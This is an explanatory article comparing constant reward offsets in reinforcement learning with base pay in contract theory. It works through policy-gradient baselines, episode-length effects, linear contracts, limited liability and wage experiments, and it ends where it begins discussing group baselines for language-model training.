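# Why constant reward offsets behave differently from base pay for reinforcement learners

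## Rewards, wages and the ways to add a constant

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, a scoring rule chosen by the developer gives each step a number called the reward, and the training procedure changes the program so that it collects more reward in future. A constant reward offset is a fixed number that the developer adds to the reward. It resembles base pay, the part of a wage that does not depend on measured performance, but its effects can differ. An employer who raises everyone's base pay by 10 expects about the same effort from the staff and more applicants for the next vacancy. When a developer adds 10 to every reward, the extra applicants have no obvious counterpart, because programs do not apply to be trained, and the program's behavior may not stay the same. The offset can have no effect, change how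 fast the program learns, or change what it learns to do, depending on where the developer adds the constant and whether the program can affect how long a run of the task lasts.

The employer's expectation has some experimental support. On effort, de Ree, Muralidharan and colleagues (2015), in *Double for Nothing*, studied Indonesian teachers who were already in their posts and whose pay doubled with no conditions attached. After two and three years the researchers found no improvement in measures of teacher effort and no effect on what students learned. (Several economic theories predict otherwise, and one result about teachers does not dispose of them.)

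*Strengthening State Capabilities* (Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi, 2013) found that higher posted wages for public-sector jobs in Mexico attracted more able candidates and made candidates more likely to accept an offer. It estimated the elasticity of labour supply at around 2, so a 1% higher wage brings in roughly 2% more labour. *I Still Haven’t Found What I’m Looking For* (2021), a field experiment on a Chinese job board, randomly varied the wage offers on real jobs across three ranges, and higher offers raised application rates overall. Teklesselassie and Witte (2023) found a smaller response, with an elasticity of applicant numbers of 0.6 when the advert left out the salary and 0.7 when it gave one. Their experiment randomised the salary information, not the salary itself, so the 0.6 may partly reflect other attractions of better-paid jobs.

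### The reinforcement-learning loop

The program that learns is the agent, and everything it interacts with is the environment. In Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the two exchange signals at discrete time steps. The agent receives a description of the current situation, called the state, and selects an action. One step later, the environment sends back a new state and a reward, which Sutton and Barto describe as "a simple number". A robot learning to leave a maze might receive −1 for every step before it gets out, so a quick escape gives a higher total reward than a slow one. A chess program might receive +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for everything else.

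A policy is the rule by which the agent acts: for each state, it gives the probability of each available action. In most current systems the policy is a neural network, and its behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, the parameters. Training changes the parameters. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, an overview of the field, writes the change as

$$\theta_t = \mathcal{A}(\theta_{t-1}, a_t, z_t, r_t)$$

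where $\theta$ stands for the parameters, $a_t$ for the action, $z_t$ for the agent's internal state and $r_t$ for the reward. The learning algorithm $\mathcal{A}$ takes in the old parameters together with a record of what happened, and puts out new parameters. The reward is one of the inputs to that calculation. No money moves, and the agent ends up with no balance that it could save or spend. The developer also keeps control of the scoring: Sutton and Barto place the computation of reward outside the agent, on the ground that it defines the task and so must lie beyond the agent's power to change at will.

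What the agent should maximise is the return, the sum of rewards from a given step onward:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \cdots$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. With $\gamma = 0$, only the next reward counts. In an example from Murphy with $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 for reaching a goal is worth 0.86 if the agent needs 15 steps to get there and 0.84 if it needs 17. Discounting also keeps an endless sum of rewards finite. A reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 for $\gamma = 0.9$ and 100 for $\gamma = 0.99$. The value of a state under a policy is the expected return from that state if the agent follows the policy from there on.

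An episodic task is one that ends and restarts, and each run, such as a game of chess or a trip through a maze, is an episode. A continuing task, such as controlling an industrial process, has no end. The length of an episode may depend on chance, on the agent, or on both. Murphy gives the example of a conversation with a chatbot, whose length depends on the chatbot's decisions and the user's replies. When an episode ends, the agent collects no more reward. Textbooks treat the end as a state that leads only to itself and gives a reward of zero forever, so that a single formula for the return covers both kinds of task. The value of that final state is therefore zero by convention, and stays zero whatever the developer adds to the rewards that come before it.

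### The employment contract

Economists have their own model of how one party gets another to do something. They call the employer the principal and the worker the agent, but "agent" already means the learner in reinforcement learning, so this section uses "employer" and "worker". *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) describes the usual version, known as the problem of hidden effort. The worker picks one of several actions, each with a cost to the worker. The action makes some outcomes more likely than others, and the employer cares about the outcome. The employer sees the outcome but not the action, so the contract can attach payments only to outcomes.

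Their running example has three levels of effort and three outcomes, worth 0, 1 and 7 to the employer. Idleness costs the worker nothing and always produces the outcome worth 0. Moderate effort costs 1 and produces the outcomes worth 1 and 7 with equal probability. High effort costs 2 and raises the chance of the best outcome to five in six. An employer who sees the outcome worth 1 cannot tell whether the worker made a moderate effort or a high one and had bad luck.

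Now suppose the contract pays 0, 1 and 3 for the three outcomes. An idle worker gains nothing. Moderate effort has an expected payment of 2 and a cost of 1, for a net gain of 1. High effort has an expected payment of 8/3 and a cost of 2, for a net gain of 2/3, so the worker chooses moderate effort. If the employer instead pays 3 for the best outcome and nothing for the other two, moderate and high effort each give the worker a net gain of 1/2. Dütting and colleagues follow the usual convention that the worker breaks such a tie in the employer's favour, so the worker chooses high effort. Payments that vary with the outcome, as these do, are performance pay.

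Base pay is the part of a wage that does not vary. A contract that pays 10, 11 and 13 adds base pay of 10 to the earlier payments of 0, 1 and 3. To show what base pay can do, the model also needs an outside option, which is what the worker gets by refusing the contract or leaving it. Dütting and colleagues represent opting out as an action with zero cost, which works while idleness earns nothing. But when base pay is 10, an idle worker under contract collects 10 and someone who refused the contract does not, so the model must distinguish between them. The participation constraint requires the contract to be worth at least as much to the worker as the outside option.

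AI services are also sold in a real market, and their prices are easy to confuse with rewards. Dütting and colleagues consider a brand that uses an AI agent to create marketing content. Providers such as OpenAI and Anthropic usually charge for such work by the token (a fragment of text) or by subscription, whereas a performance-based contract would tie the charge to profit or audience engagement. Either way, a customer pays a company. These payments are separate from the rewards used to train the model, so either could be doubled without changing the other.

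### Four places to put a constant

The instruction "add 10 to the reward" is ambiguous. In the maze, for example, with a reward of −1 per step and no discounting, escaping in 5 steps gives a return of −5 and escaping in 20 steps gives a return of −20.

A developer can leave these rewards alone and put the constant inside the learning algorithm as a baseline, a number that the algorithm subtracts from the return when it computes the update. The baseline must not depend on the action being scored. With a baseline of −8, the 5-step escape enters the update as +3 and the 20-step escape as −12. A common choice is the average of past rewards, so that the update reflects how much better or worse than average each result was. In the simple setting where Sutton and Barto introduce the idea, the expected update is the same whether the baseline is 0 or 1,000.

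A per-episode constant adds the same amount to every episode's return, however long the episode lasts. A constant of 10 turns a return of −5 into 5 and −20 into −10. If the robot never finds the exit and the developer cuts the run off after 50 steps, the return also rises by 10, from −50 to −40.

With a per-step constant, the developer adds the same number to the reward at every step until the episode ends. Adding 10 raises the robot's reward per step from −1 to 9. The 5-step escape gains 50 and the 20-step escape gains 200, so the total added grows with the time the robot spends in the maze. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) points out that in tasks of varying length, such a constant can change whether ending the episode is desirable.

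In several standard test problems, the per-step constant is the whole reward during the episode rather than an addition to another reward. *Analyzing and Bridging the Gap between Maximizing Total Reward and Discounted Reward* (2024) lists grid worlds, CartPole (balancing a pole on a moving cart) and MountainCar (driving an underpowered car up a hill) as common tasks with a constant reward. In Sutton and Barto's episodic version of pole balancing, the agent receives +1 for every step on which the pole has not fallen, so the return is the number of steps until it falls.

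The developer can also attach the constant to one event, such as finishing. A bonus of 10 for reaching the exit raises the returns of the 5-step and 20-step escapes by 10 each and leaves the run that timed out at −50. If every run ends at the exit and there is no discounting, this bonus is equivalent to a per-episode constant. With discounting, the two differ because each step of delay reduces the bonus's value at the start of the episode. On Murphy's figures, a bonus of 10 at the exit is worth 8.6 at the start of a 15-step escape and 8.4 at the start of a 17-step one.

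Pay comes in some of the same forms. A signing bonus resembles the per-episode constant, an hourly or monthly wage resembles the per-step constant, and a completion bonus resembles the reward for an event. The baseline has no counterpart because it changes the learner's calculations but not the terms of the task. The developer who literally adds 10 to every reward is adding a per-step constant, which is most like a raise in monthly salary, since the worker receives it for as long as the job lasts.

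### The best policy and the course of learning

We can ask whether each of these constants changes which policy is best, and whether it changes what a learner does while learning. The answers can differ, and much of the confusion about reward offsets comes from treating an answer to one question as an answer to the other.

An optimal policy is one whose expected return from every state is at least as high as that of any other policy. Which policies are optimal depends on the task, the rewards and the discount factor, but not on the learning algorithm. Sutton and Barto ask readers to prove that adding a constant $c$ to every reward in a continuing task adds the same amount to the value of every state under every policy, and so does not change how policies compare. In the next exercise, they ask whether the same is true of an episodic task such as running a maze.

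In a continuing task, adding a constant $c$ to every reward raises every value by $c/(1-\gamma)$. If $c$ is 10 and $\gamma$ is 0.99, every value rises by 1,000. The optimal policy stays the same because the agent chooses by comparing values, and they all rise equally. A learning algorithm, however, has to estimate those values from experience. *Reward Centering* (Naik, Wan and colleagues, 2024) found that standard methods performed much worse in continuing tasks after a constant shift in the rewards, while versions that subtracted the average reward were unaffected. The standard methods had to learn a large common offset alongside the small differences that matter for choosing an action, and errors in the offset can hide those differences.

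A constant that has no effect on the best policy may still change the system a developer ends up with, as well as how long training takes. Sutton and Barto warn that agents rarely learn an optimal policy in practice, because the tasks of interest would require too much computation. Training usually stops short of that policy, and where it stops depends on the course of learning, which the constant can alter.

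The contract model assumes a worker who knows the payments, costs and odds from the outset and picks the best action in one go. An employer can use it to work out which effort is best for the worker under a given contract, but it doesn't cover a worker who is still learning. It does give the worker an option that the reinforcement-learning loop appears to lack, which is to look at the whole contract and decline it. The loop begins when the agent receives its first state, and from then on the agent can only choose actions within the task. Some of those actions may end the episode, which is the closest the loop comes to letting the agent quit.

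## What base pay does in an employment contract

A worker who can decline a contract decides whether to take the job and, if so, how hard to work. The economic model of hidden effort separates these decisions by fixing the order of events. In the version in lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare, the employer makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer to a worker who has a known alternative. A worker who accepts is guaranteed the base pay before choosing how hard to work, and the employer pays once the outcome is known.

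### The two constraints

Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, wrote the employer's problem in a form that economists still use. Let $x$ be output, $s(x)$ the payment for that output, and $e$ the worker's effort. The worker gets utility $U(s(x))$ from the money and loses $V(e)$ from the effort. The employer looks for the payment rule and the level of effort that are best for the employer, subject to two conditions:

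$$E[U(s(x))] - V(e) \ge u_0$$

$$e \text{ maximises } E[U(s(x))] - V(e') \text{ over every possible effort } e'$$

The participation constraint requires that the contract be worth at least as much to the worker as the outside option, whose value is $u_0$. In Holmstrom's account, a market or negotiation sets this minimum. The incentive constraint requires that the worker prefer, under the contract, the effort the employer wants. This second constraint is needed only because the employer can't observe effort. Otherwise the contract could pay for the agreed effort and penalise anything else.

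Suppose the worker's utility rises by the same amount at every level of output. The left side of the participation constraint rises by that amount, so the job becomes more attractive. In the incentive constraint, the value of every effort level also rises by that amount, so the ranking of effort levels doesn't change. But an employer adds money, which the function $U$ converts into utility. Base pay leaves effort unchanged only if a fixed sum of money also affects the value of every effort level equally.

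Most early work on the employer's problem replaced the incentive constraint with a weaker condition, that a very small change in effort should make no difference to the worker. Hart and Grossman (1983), in *An Analysis of the Principal-Agent Problem*, point out that this is generally invalid, as James Mirrlees had shown, because a worker can meet the condition and still prefer a quite different level of effort. Their alternative is to find the best way of getting the worker to choose each action, and then compare the actions. It works if the worker's ranking of gambles over income doesn't depend on the action. When there are finitely many actions and the worker cares only about expected money, as in the example from Dütting and colleagues with three levels of effort, the problem for each action is a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem that is easy to solve.

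### The linear contract

The role of base pay is easiest to see when the wage is linear in output. Let output be $x = e + \varepsilon$, where $e$ is the worker's effort and $\varepsilon$ is normally distributed noise with mean zero and variance $v$. The wage is $w = a + bx$, where $a$ is the base pay and $b$ is the share of output paid to the worker. Effort costs the worker $e^2/2$ in money terms. The employer cares only about expected profit.

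The worker dislikes risk, and has what economists call constant absolute risk aversion: the worker's dislike of a given gamble is the same whether the worker is rich or poor. A number $r$ measures its strength, and the utility function is

$$-\exp\left(-r\left(w - \tfrac{e^2}{2}\right)\right)$$

If income is normally distributed with mean $m$ and variance $s^2$, the expected value of this utility is $-\exp(-r(m - rs^2/2))$. The worker therefore values the risky income as much as a certain payment of $m - rs^2/2$, known as the certainty equivalent. Under the linear contract, the mean wage net of effort cost is $a + be - e^2/2$. Its variance is $b^2v$, since the worker bears a share $b$ of each shock. The certainty equivalent is

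$$a + be - \frac{e^2}{2} - \frac{rb^2v}{2}$$

The worker chooses $e$ to make this as large as possible. Neither $a$ nor the last term contains $e$, so both drop out of the choice. One more unit of effort brings in $b$ and costs $e$, and the worker stops where the two are equal:

$$e = b$$

The payoff has a single peak in $e$, so the small-change condition that Mirrlees criticised is safe here. Effort depends on the share alone.

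Now the employer sets $a$ and $b$. Expected profit is output minus the wage, or $e - a - be$, which becomes $b - a - b^2$ once $e = b$. With the same substitution the participation constraint is

$$a + \frac{b^2}{2} - \frac{rb^2v}{2} \ge u_0$$

An employer who offered more than this minimum could cut $a$ by a cent and gain a cent, with no loss of effort. So the employer lowers $a$ until the two sides are equal:

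$$a = u_0 - \frac{b^2(1 - rv)}{2}$$

Putting this into the profit gives $b - b^2(1+rv)/2 - u_0$. The slope with respect to $b$ is $1 - b(1+rv)$, and it reaches zero at

$$b = \frac{1}{1+rv}$$

The outside option $u_0$ appears in the formula for base pay $a$ but not in the formula for the share, so a worker with better alternatives gets higher base pay and puts in the same effort.

When $rv = 1$ and the worker's outside option is worth 0.1, the best share is 0.5, effort is 0.5, and base pay is 0.1. Expected output is 0.5 and the expected wage is 0.1 + 0.25 = 0.35, which leaves an expected profit of 0.15. If the employer raises base pay to 0.2, effort stays at 0.5 and expected profit falls to 0.05. If the employer cuts base pay to 0.05, the worker refuses the job because it is worth only 0.05 to them, less than the outside option.

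Within limits, base pay only divides a fixed surplus between the worker and the employer. At a share of 0.5, that surplus is 0.25 after subtracting the cost of effort and the worker's dislike of risk. Both sides are willing to sign at any base pay from 0.1 to 0.25. Below that range the worker would refuse the job, and above it the employer would rather not hire.

Linear contracts have a justification beyond simpler algebra. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1987), in *Aggregation and Linearity in the Provision of Intertemporal Incentives*, study a worker who acts repeatedly while the employer sees only totals such as revenue or profit. With exponential utility of the kind used above, the best contract is linear in those totals. They argue that this is partly because a worker with many ways to act can exploit a complicated pay formula. For example, a salesperson who earns a bonus for passing a monthly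 target can hold back a sale until the month in which it counts. Edmans and Gabaix (2008), in *Tractability and Detail-Neutrality in Incentive Contracting*, reach linear contracts for any utility function, provided that effort has a monetary cost and the worker acts after seeing the noise in each period. That timing also makes base pay neutral, because a worker who already knows the noise faces no risk when choosing effort and picks the effort that leaves the most money.

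*Self-respecting worker in the precarious gig economy* (Bihary, Csóka and colleagues, 2025) replaces the market outside option in the participation constraint with a weighted average of the worker's past earnings, net of effort. A worker who is offered less than that average rejects the offer, stays idle, and gradually comes to accept less. Once the worker accepts a contract, effort still depends only on the worker's share of output. But higher fixed pay now raises the offer the employer must make later, which gives a forward-looking employer another reason to keep fixed pay low.

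### Fixed pay as insurance

Base pay also helps determine who bears risk, but only together with the share. Raising the base $a$ alone does not change the worker's risk. Lowering the share $b$ reduces it, because if bad luck cuts output by 1, the worker loses $b$ and the employer loses the rest. As the share falls, more of the expected wage has to come from the base. The table gives the best contract for three values of $rv$, with the outside option fixed at 0.1.

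| $rv$ | Share $b$ and effort | Base pay $a$ | Expected wage | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.1625 | 0.225 | 0.025 |

In the first row, either the worker doesn't mind risk or there is none. The worker keeps all the output and pays the employer 0.4 for the job. The employer would make the same profit if it could see effort and paid a flat wage of 0.6 for an effort of 1. This agrees with Harris and Raviv (1979), who found that an employer gains nothing by monitoring a risk-neutral worker. Base pay makes up 29% of the expected wage in the second row and 72% in the third. Insuring the worker reduces the employer's profit because it weakens the incentive to work. With a share of zero, the worker would be fully insured and, in this model, would make no effort.

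Herbst (2025), in *Asymmetric Information in Wage Contracts*, measured how much workers value such insurance and how it affects their output. He recruited 3,030 people on Prolific, an online labour platform, to type up handwritten text for five minutes. Everyone received \$1.00 for taking the job. A control group also earned 3 cents per correct sentence. Workers in seventeen other groups could choose between this piece rate and a fixed payment, which ranged across groups from the equivalent of \$1.20 to \$21 an hour. After they had chosen but before they began, Herbst randomly selected half of those who had accepted one of the lower fixed offers and raised their pay to \$21 an hour. The workers learned only afterwards that they had been in an experiment.

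The surprise raise comes close to a direct test of the claim that base pay does not affect effort. The workers had already accepted the job, so the raise could not change who was doing it, and it did not depend on output. Herbst found no significant effect. With a 95% margin of error, the estimates in Herbst's slides imply that going from \$3 to \$21 an hour raised output by about 4% at most. But the job was only five minutes of typing for a stranger, so gratitude or loyalty had little chance to affect effort.

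Replacing the piece rate with fixed pay lowered output by \$0.51 an hour at piece-rate prices, or 6.39% of the average. The linear model correctly predicts a reduction but greatly overstates it, since it implies that workers with a share of zero would type nothing. One likely reason they kept typing is that clients on Prolific can reject bad work, in which case workers lose the payment and their approval rating suffers. As Herbst notes, this gives even workers on fixed pay a reason to meet a minimum standard.

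The level of the fixed wage clearly affected who accepted it. About 21% of people accepted offers of \$3 an hour or less, and 74% accepted offers above \$10. Herbst also compared workers who received the same \$21 after accepting different offers. Those who had accepted \$3 or less produced \$5.65 worth of output an hour, and those who had accepted \$10.80 or more produced \$7.47. A higher fixed wage attracted more productive people but barely changed their effort, which matches the theory that base pay affects the participation constraint and not the incentive constraint.

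Herbst estimates that 61% of these workers would accept a fixed wage below what their output would earn at the piece rate, but that only 54% would get one in a competitive market. Employers who cannot tell which workers are more productive have to base the wage on the average output of everyone who accepts it, and that wage is too low to attract some of the more productive workers. The resulting loss is small, 3 to 4 cents per hour of work. Workers who underestimate how fast they type would make the same choice as workers who dislike risk, and Herbst does not claim that dislike of risk explains the demand for fixed pay.

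### When base pay cannot go below zero

The contract in the first row of the table requires the worker to pay the employer 0.4. Most labour contracts rule this out through limited liability, a floor on payments that is usually zero. Liu (2025), in *Dynamic Reward Design*, gives two reasons for the floor: it is the convention, and workers such as ride-share drivers often lack the cash to pay up front.

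The floor can leave a worker with more than is needed to make the job worth taking. Suppose that effort raises the chance of success from 0.4 to 0.8 and costs the worker 1, that the worker doesn't mind risk, and that the outside option is worth zero. The employer pays a bonus $B$ for success and nothing for failure. The worker makes the effort if

$$0.8B - 1 \ge 0.4B$$

so the bonus must be at least 2.5. At that bonus the worker expects to receive 2 and bears a cost of 1, for a surplus of 1. A smaller bonus would still be enough to make the job attractive, but the worker would stop making the effort.

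With a base pay of −1, the worker would pay 1 after a failure and receive 1.5 after a success. The gap would still be 2.5, so the incentive would be the same, but the worker's surplus would fall to zero. Limited liability forbids negative pay, so the employer has to pay 2 to obtain an effort that costs the worker only 1. If success is worth 4 to the employer, the effort adds 1.6 in expected value. This is more than the effort costs the worker but less than the employer would have to pay for it, so the employer accepts a worker who makes no effort.

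Limited liability also changes how an employer responds when workers have better alternatives. In the linear contract, all of the extra pay went into the base. *Motivational investments and financial incentives* (Ghatak and Wahhaj, 2025) shows that when pay cannot fall below zero, the employer should put the extra pay into the bonus instead. The employer can improve any contract with a fixed payment by lowering that payment and raising the bonus enough to keep the worker equally well off, because effort and profit both rise.

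Suppose success is worth 1, its probability equals the worker's effort $e$, and effort costs $e^2/2$. With no base pay, the most profitable bonus is 0.5, which gives an effort of 0.5, a profit of 0.25 and a surplus of 0.125 for the worker. An outside option of 0.1 makes no difference, since the job is already worth more than that. If the outside option rises to 0.2, the employer could keep the worker by adding base pay of 0.075, which would leave a profit of 0.175. Raising the bonus to about 0.63 would also keep the worker, but it would increase effort to 0.63 and leave a higher profit of 0.23. Because the employer had been holding the bonus down to limit the worker's surplus, the worker's outside option can now affect effort, unlike in the linear contract.

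Negative base pay exists where workers or small businesses can afford it. A franchisee pays a chain an initial fee and then keeps much of the profit from running the shop. Taxi drivers often have a similar arrangement, and Herbst discusses ride-share contracts in which drivers pay a fixed weekly lease in return for a larger share of each fare. More productive drivers tend to choose these contracts, as one would expect, since a driver with few fares would struggle to cover the lease.

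A deposit can have some of the same effects. In an example from Liu, a worker accepts a job before learning what a day's work will cost them, which is equally likely to be any amount from \$0 to \$10. The employer can see whether the worker shows up, but not the worker's cost. The employer takes \$100 in advance and promises to return it, with \$5 in pay, if the worker does the job. A risk-neutral worker accepts, because \$5 is the average cost, and then works even if the cost turns out to be \$10. Without the deposit, a worker offered \$5 shows up only when the cost is below \$5. Liu finds that an employer who cannot demand a deposit should hold back all pay until the end, so that a worker who quits early forfeits it. Uber uses a similar bonus for drivers who complete a set number of trips in a row.

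### What the neutrality result assumes

In the linear contract model, base pay doesn't affect effort because the model leaves out several things, three of which matter most for base pay. Holmström's (2016) Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, describes how his work began with "models narrowly focused on pay for performance" and widened to include workers with several tasks and firms that also motivate people by nonfinancial means.

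The model has no wealth effects. Under constant absolute risk aversion, with effort measured in money, extra base pay multiplies the worker's utility by the same factor at every level of effort, so the best effort cannot change. Other utility functions do not have this property. Holmstrom's 1979 paper works through the case of a machine repairer whose effort $e$ equals the average time $x$ until the machine breaks down. The repairer's utility from a wage $w$ is $2\sqrt{w}$, and effort costs $e^2$ in units of utility. In his numerical solution the pay is $(1/4 + x/2)^2$ and the repairer chooses an effort of 0.5. Now add 1 to the pay for every outcome. Solving the repairer's choice again gives an effort of about 0.2. An extra unit of money means less to someone who already has plenty, while the effort is as unpleasant as before. (A reinforcement learner's return needs no conversion from money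 into utility, because the return is already what the algorithm is built to maximise.)

The model also leaves out dismissal. The worker collects $a$ whatever happens, and the relationship ends once the employer has paid. If the employer can fire someone for poor work, the worker risks losing the base pay, so a higher base can raise effort. This is the idea behind efficiency wages. The threat of rejection on Prolific is a mild version of this.

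Finally, the worker feels no wish to reciprocate a raise by working harder, unlike workers in theories of gift exchange.

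## Why a baseline leaves the policy gradient unchanged

In the linear contract, base pay does not affect the worker's choice because it raises the value of every level of effort equally. A policy-gradient algorithm makes each action the agent tries more or less likely in proportion to its reward, without comparing it to the alternatives. If a developer adds 10 to every reward, the algorithm strengthens almost every action the agent tries, including the bad ones. On average these extra increases cancel, because the probabilities of the actions always sum to one and an action can only gain probability that other actions lose.

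### Deriving the gradient

Consider first a task with a single step. The policy picks action $a$ with probability $\pi(a)$, which depends on the parameters $\theta$, and the action earns a reward $R(a)$. The expected reward is

$$J(\theta) = \sum_a \pi(a)\,R(a)$$

The gradient $\nabla J$ is the list of slopes of $J$ with respect to each parameter, and a policy-gradient method moves the parameters a small distance along it. The rewards don't depend on the parameters, so $\nabla J = \sum_a \nabla\pi(a)\,R(a)$. The algorithm can't compute this sum directly, because it sees the reward only for the action the agent tried. But the slope of a logarithm is the slope of the quantity divided by the quantity itself, so $\nabla\pi(a) = \pi(a)\,\nabla\log\pi(a)$, and therefore

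$$\nabla J = \sum_a \pi(a)\,R(a)\,\nabla\log\pi(a) = E\left[R(a)\,\nabla\log\pi(a)\right]$$

The right-hand side is an average over actions the policy takes, so a single trial gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient. Any one estimate may be far off, but the average over many trials is correct.

Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a family of learning rules called REINFORCE. After each trial, the rule changes the parameters by

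$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\,(r - b)\,\nabla\log\pi(a)$$

where $\alpha$ sets the step size, $r$ is the reward and $b$ is the baseline. Williams calls $\nabla\log\pi(a)$ the eligibility. It is the direction in which the parameters must move to make the action more likely. The baseline was part of the method from the start, since the O and the second R in REINFORCE stand for "offset reinforcement".

Longer tasks add a complication, because a change in the policy also changes which states the agent visits. The policy gradient theorem, which Sutton, McAllester and colleagues (2000), in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, proved for both discounted and average reward, shows that the gradient needs no separate term for this:

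$$\nabla J = \sum_s d(s) \sum_a \nabla\pi(a \mid s)\,Q(s,a)$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy afterwards. The weight $d(s)$ is how often the agent visits $s$, with later visits discounted.

For discounted reward, the proof starts from the value of a state, $V(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,Q(s,a)$. Its gradient with respect to the policy parameters has two parts, one from the change in the action probabilities at $s$ and one from the change in $Q$. For a given action, the immediate reward and the probability of reaching each next state don't depend on the parameters, so the change in $Q$ is the discounted expected change in the value of the next state. Splitting that change in the same way, and repeating this for each later state, leaves a discounted sum of the first part over every state the agent visits, which is the policy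 gradient theorem.

### Why the baseline adds zero

Now subtract a baseline $b(s)$ from the return. At each state, the gradient changes by this amount, with a minus sign:

$$\sum_a \nabla\pi(a \mid s)\,b(s) = b(s)\,\nabla\sum_a \pi(a \mid s) = b(s)\,\nabla 1 = 0$$

The action probabilities in each state sum to one whatever the parameters are, so their slopes sum to zero. Sutton and colleagues point out that adding any function of the state to the value estimates therefore leaves the gradient unchanged, although it can substantially change the variance of the gradient estimates. In a one-step task, adding a constant $c$ to every reward is the same as using a baseline of $-c$.

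The proof requires that the baseline not depend on the sampled action, since otherwise $b$ cannot be factored out of the sum. For example, a baseline equal to the reward just received would make every update zero. Williams allows a running average of past rewards as long as it excludes the current one. The estimate also requires actions sampled from the current policy, because $E$ is an average under that policy's probabilities.

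An example shows what the offset does to individual trials. A program chooses between a better action, with reward 1, and a worse one, with reward 0. It has one parameter, $w$, and picks the better action with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-w})$. Williams shows that the eligibility for this kind of program is $1-p$ after the better action and $-p$ after the worse one. At $w = 0$ the two actions are equally likely, and the eligibilities are ½ and −½.

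With a constant $c$ added to both rewards, a trial of the better action gives a gradient estimate of $(1+c)/2$, and a trial of the worse action gives $-c/2$. The average is

$$\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1+c}{2} - \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{c}{2} = \frac{1}{4}$$

for every $c$. The two estimates lie $(1+2c)/2$ apart, and the variance of two equally likely values is the square of half the gap between them, or $(1+2c)^2/16$.

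| Offset $c$ | Estimate after better action | Estimate after worse action | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | −4.5 | 5 | 0.25 | 22.6 |
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.0625 |
| 10 | 5.5 | −5 | 0.25 | 27.6 |

With an offset of 10, trying the worse action moves the parameter by −5, which makes the worse action more likely. Only the slightly larger push of 5.5 from the better action gives learning the right direction on average. A developer would need 441 times as many trials to estimate the gradient as precisely as with no offset. (The size of the pushes can also affect learning in ways that variance doesn't capture.)

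An offset of −0.5 subtracts the average reward, and here it removes the noise completely. The average reward isn't always the best baseline, though *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) describes the expected return as the choice that minimises variance. Suppose training has raised the probability of the better action to 0.8. With no baseline, the variance is 0.0064. Subtracting the average reward of 0.8 raises it ninefold to 0.0576, while a baseline of 0.2 reduces it to zero.

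The reason is that the rare action now has a much larger eligibility, −0.8 against 0.2, so its reward matters more to the noise. The best baseline weights each reward by the squared size of the eligibility:

$$b^* = \frac{E\left[R\,\lVert\nabla\log\pi\rVert^2\right]}{E\left[\lVert\nabla\log\pi\rVert^2\right]}$$

In *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, Han and Hu (2026) trace this formula to Greensmith and colleagues and note that it equals the average reward only if the reward is uncorrelated with that squared size.

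### When the samples come from another policy

Large training systems for language models often break the requirement that actions come from the current policy. They typically generate text with one program and compute gradients with another, and numerical differences between the two can produce different probabilities from the same parameters. The text may also come from a slightly older version of the model.

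If the two-action program gives both actions equal probability but the software generating the trials picks the better one 60% of the time, the average estimate becomes $0.3 + 0.1c$. An offset of $c = -10$ makes the estimate −0.7, so training would favour the worse action.

The usual correction, importance sampling, multiplies each estimate by the ratio of the two policies' probabilities for the action. Here the ratios are 5/6 and 5/4, and they bring the average back to 0.25 for every $c$. For a long answer, the ratio is a product of many per-token ratios, each slightly different from 1, and it can become very large, so developers often cap it. With a cap of 1, the average in the example is $0.25 + 0.05c$, which again depends on the offset and is negative when $c$ is below −5.

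Han and Hu restore the invariance by estimating a covariance. They subtract the product of the average reward and the average weighted eligibility, which gives 0.22 for every offset in the example. The cap still makes this estimate differ slightly from the true gradient.

### From one action to a whole episode

The argument for single actions also works for whole episodes. Let $P(\tau)$ be the probability that the agent and the environment together produce the sequence of events $\tau$. If every episode eventually ends, these probabilities sum to one over all possible sequences, long and short. Adding a constant $c$ to the return of every episode therefore adds

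$$\sum_\tau \nabla P(\tau)\,c = c\,\nabla 1 = 0$$

to the gradient. A per-episode constant has no effect on the expected update, even if episodes differ in length, because each receives the same amount.

A per-step constant adds $c\,T(\tau)$ to the undiscounted return, where $T(\tau)$ is the number of steps. Its contribution is

$$\sum_\tau \nabla P(\tau)\,c\,T(\tau) = c\,\nabla E[T]$$

which is zero if the parameters have no influence on the expected length. When every episode lasts exactly 50 steps, for instance, the per-step constant is a per-episode constant of $50c$. In a continuing task with discounting, it adds $c/(1-\gamma)$ to the return from every state, which is a valid baseline. But if an action can end the episode, the number of constants still to come depends on the action, and the proof fails. A positive constant then pushes the policy towards longer episodes, and more samples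 only measure that push more accurately.

### Group baselines for language models

In training a language model, the prompt is the state, and the whole answer can count as a single action. A grader scores the finished answer, for example with 1 if a mathematical solution is correct and 0 if it isn't. Proximal policy optimisation, long the standard method, gets its baseline from a critic, a second network that learns to predict the return. The critic requires substantial computing resources because it is often about as large as the model being trained. A less demanding alternative is to sample several answers to the same prompt and compare their scores.

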